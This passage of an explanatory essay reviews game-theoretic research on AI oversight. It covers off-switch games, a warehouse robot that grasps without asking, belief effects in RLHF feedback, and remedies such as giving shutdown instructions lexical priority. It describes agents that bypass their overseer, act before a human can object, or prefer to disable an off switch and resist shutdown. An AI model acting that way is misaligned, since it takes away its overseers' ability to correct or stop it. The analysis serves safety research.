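Between the extremes, informing the human better can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with version numbers 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the human sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, the assistant should run one type of code at once and wait only with the other, which earns 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. Communication can have a similar effect. An assistant that can report everything it has seen loses nothing by always waiting, but in some games one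 extra message changes the best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Under the shared prior, these changes don't harm the human, because each raises the expected payoff. If her prior differs from the assistant's, she may not regard them as improvements.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost for asking. Here the human privately knows how much she values each outcome, and the robot privately knows how good its proposal is. Tong too assumes a common prior. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which gives the grasp an expected value of −840. With a sound bracket, the grasp would be worth 430. The operator cannot see the bracket and gives failure a probability of 0.3, so she expects

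0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = +49

She would allow the grasp if the robot asked her. The robot predicts that asking would change nothing and incur a penalty of 100, so it grasps without asking.

The operator would intervene if she put the probability that the bracket fails above 430/1270, or about 0.34. A small change in her prior can therefore decide whether oversight happens. If her prior were 0.35, she would stop the grasp when asked, and asking would be worthwhile for the robot.

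Her prior matters because she learns nothing from being asked. If the robot asked exactly when the bracket was failing, and she knew this, she would know from the request alone to stop the grasp. The robot is also unsure whether she minds accidents enough to want the grasp stopped. Tong shows that asking is then worthwhile if the robot puts the probability that she does above 100/840, or about 0.12, whatever the prior probability of a failing bracket.

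But she must also believe that the robot asks only for good reason. Suppose her prior probability that a bracket will fail is 1%. A request will then persuade her to stop the grasp only if she believes the robot asks about fewer than 2% of sound brackets. So a request can overcome a disagreement about shelves if she and the robot already agree about how reliable the robot is.

### Feedback depends on beliefs too

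*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to agents that learn what to aim for from human feedback. The human first sends the robot a list of comparisons between options, such as two amounts of butter in a risotto. The robot starts with a prior over possible utility functions, uses the comparisons to estimate the human's utility, and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her.

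Deferring to the human is provably always optimal if she is rational and the robot is uncertain about her utility, and provably never optimal if her choices are noisy and the robot is certain. The second result holds even if the robot's certainty is unjustified, so a robot that is sure of a mistaken estimate would also bypass her. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

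Benavoli and colleagues assume that the prior is common knowledge, and they concede that this is unlikely in real applications. Their simulations don't test what happens when the assumption fails, because they draw the human's utility from the same family of distributions as the robot's prior.

The delivery example shows one way feedback can mislead an agent. Before any trips, Bob says he prefers the safe route, worth 0.5, because he gives the risky route only a 1/3 chance of success. Suppose the agent has Alice's forecast of 2/3 and assumes that Bob shares it. It will conclude that a successful delivery is worth less than 0.75 to him, although it is worth 1. This mistake can persist after evidence narrows the disagreement that caused it. If the agent settles on a value of 0.6 and then sees eight successes in ten trips, its forecast rises to 0.75. It values the risky route at 0.75 · 0.6 =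 0.45 and stays on the safe one. Bob's own forecast is now 0.625, so he would switch to the risky route.

The agent could instead ask him to compare a guaranteed success with the safe route, because his answer would not depend on his forecast.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies a related belief, a person's belief about how capable the agent is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A person who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training produces a car that drives imperfectly, following that preference may send it over the edge.

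In their model, the probability that a person prefers a stretch of behaviour is proportional to

exp(α · Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ))

A is the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the person imagines the agent would normally do in that state, assuming the agent behaves as they imagine afterwards. The discount factor is γ, and α measures how consistently the person's choices follow these advantages. Dandekar and colleagues define ideal beliefs as those whose feedback produces the best trained policy. If someone's value for one action in one state is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1−γ) in expected return, or 100δ when γ = 0.99. The proof assumes noiseless choices and a policy that stores a separate action for each state.

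A test of the idea used simulated feedback in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, where the agent made random moves at a fixed rate. An agent that made no random moves earned 7.92 when the simulated person knew this, and 1.71 when the person assumed a rate of 0.3. At a rate of 0.5, the agent earned −7.36 when the person knew the rate and −8.45 when the person assumed perfect control, meaning no random moves. The accurate belief gave the best result at three of the four rates, but at a rate of 0.1 it gave 1.47, while assuming perfect control gave 3.11.

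Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with 259 participants. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched one drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

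People who had watched the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 (the probability that a random person from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the probability of the reverse). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study is good evidence that beliefs about an agent can change feedback, but because the two videos were extreme, it is weaker evidence of how much such beliefs matter in ordinary data collection.

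One proposed remedy is to show people representative examples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for feedback. For beliefs about the environment, Gong and Zhang (2020) try to infer a person's aims together with their beliefs about the dynamics.

### Keeping the agent under oversight

A designer might make the agent less confident. If it gave the shortcut a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would be willing to wait whenever Bob followed the report. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined how uncertainty affects the value produced by a robot that gets a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, but this does not resolve the dispute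 between Bob and the agent, who disagree about which posterior is accurate.

**Judging by the human's prior.** The agent could evaluate its options with Bob's prior of 0.3 instead of its own 0.8. Acting at once would then be worth −4, and the agent would always be willing to wait. Critch and Russell's policy does the same when there is only one principal. Bob is worse off under this approach if his prior is poor. If such shortcuts actually work 80% of the time, he loses 6 on average each time he stops one at q = 0.6, and 0.5 each time the agent waits at q = 0.75. The agent must also know Bob's prior, which he may misstate or never have thought about.

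An agent that judges by Bob's prior can still have reason to bypass him. Suppose the agent, like Bob, started at 0.3 but reached 0.8 through private evidence. Bob's prior, updated on that evidence, also gives 0.8, so judging by his prior would again favour acting at once when q is below 0.8. In that case, the agent should show him the evidence.

If Bob follows the report and stops the shortcut, the agent can infer from his objection that the report was unfavourable. The calculation of 10q − 2 already accounts for this inference, which isn't enough to change the agent's mind at q = 0.75. At q = 0.6, Bob objects every time, so his objection carries no information about the report.

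The agent would have to treat Bob's prior as evidence. If it starts from even odds and counts his 0.3 and its own 0.8 as independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 · 3/7, a probability of 0.63. It would then wait whenever Bob followed the report, but it would still want to bypass him at q = 0.6, where acting is worth 2.6 and he would always stop it. Like pooling, treating his prior as evidence makes the agent's forecast worse if that prior reflects only his temperament, and it gives him a reason to exaggerate his doubts.

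A test run before the decision can settle it if Bob and the agent both see the result and trust it. If the test is right 90% of the time, a favourable result raises Bob's probability to 0.79, and an unfavourable one lowers the agent's to 0.31. Any test that is right more than 80% of the time makes them agree on what to do, whatever the result. The test takes time or money, and they may disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Bob values the 90% test at 2 compared with stopping the shortcut, while the agent values it at 1 compared with acting at once. If the test cost 1.5, Bob would pay for it, but an agent free to act would refuse it.

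The test should also happen while the off switch still works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide on its own.

If people can test a proposal only by letting the agent act, they suffer the harm while they learn. Tong considers an overseer who trusts a harmful proposal and learns only from its results. On average, she needs at least L/η results before she intervenes. L is the distance in log odds from her starting belief to the point where she would step in, and η is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of results from a harmful proposal and from a sound one. In the warehouse example, one grasp is enough, but the average loss from it is 840. If a harmful proposal instead visibly failed half the time and a sound one 40% of the time, an operator with the same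 threshold who starts at 0.1 would need between 75 and 86 harmful actions on average. The robot could reduce that number by asking, if the operator treats its requests as evidence.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over the agent's task. The agent compares its options first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers their value for the task only to break ties. No gain from the task, however large or probable, can then justify disobedience. The agent therefore stops when Bob tells it to, whether it gives the shortcut a probability of 0.8 or 0.999.

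This is the only one of the four that works without an estimate of Bob's prior, his reliability or the quality of a test. But it stops good actions too. Under the agent's prior, each stop at q = 0.6 loses 6, while under Bob's prior it avoids a loss of 4. Strict priority can also make an agent wasteful. If the agent ranks options by how likely it is to obey under each, it must accept any loss on its task to slightly reduce a one-in-a-million risk of missing an instruction.

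If the rule gives priority only to instructions that Bob has already given, the agent can take the shortcut before he has read the report, so the rule must also require the agent to wait. Benavoli and colleagues cite a proof by Thornley that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Bob's agent prefers not to be stopped because it expects 6 if he lets it proceed and nothing if he stops it.

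Bob's override does not bring his beliefs and the agent's closer together, because neither of them learns whether the shortcut he stopped would have worked.
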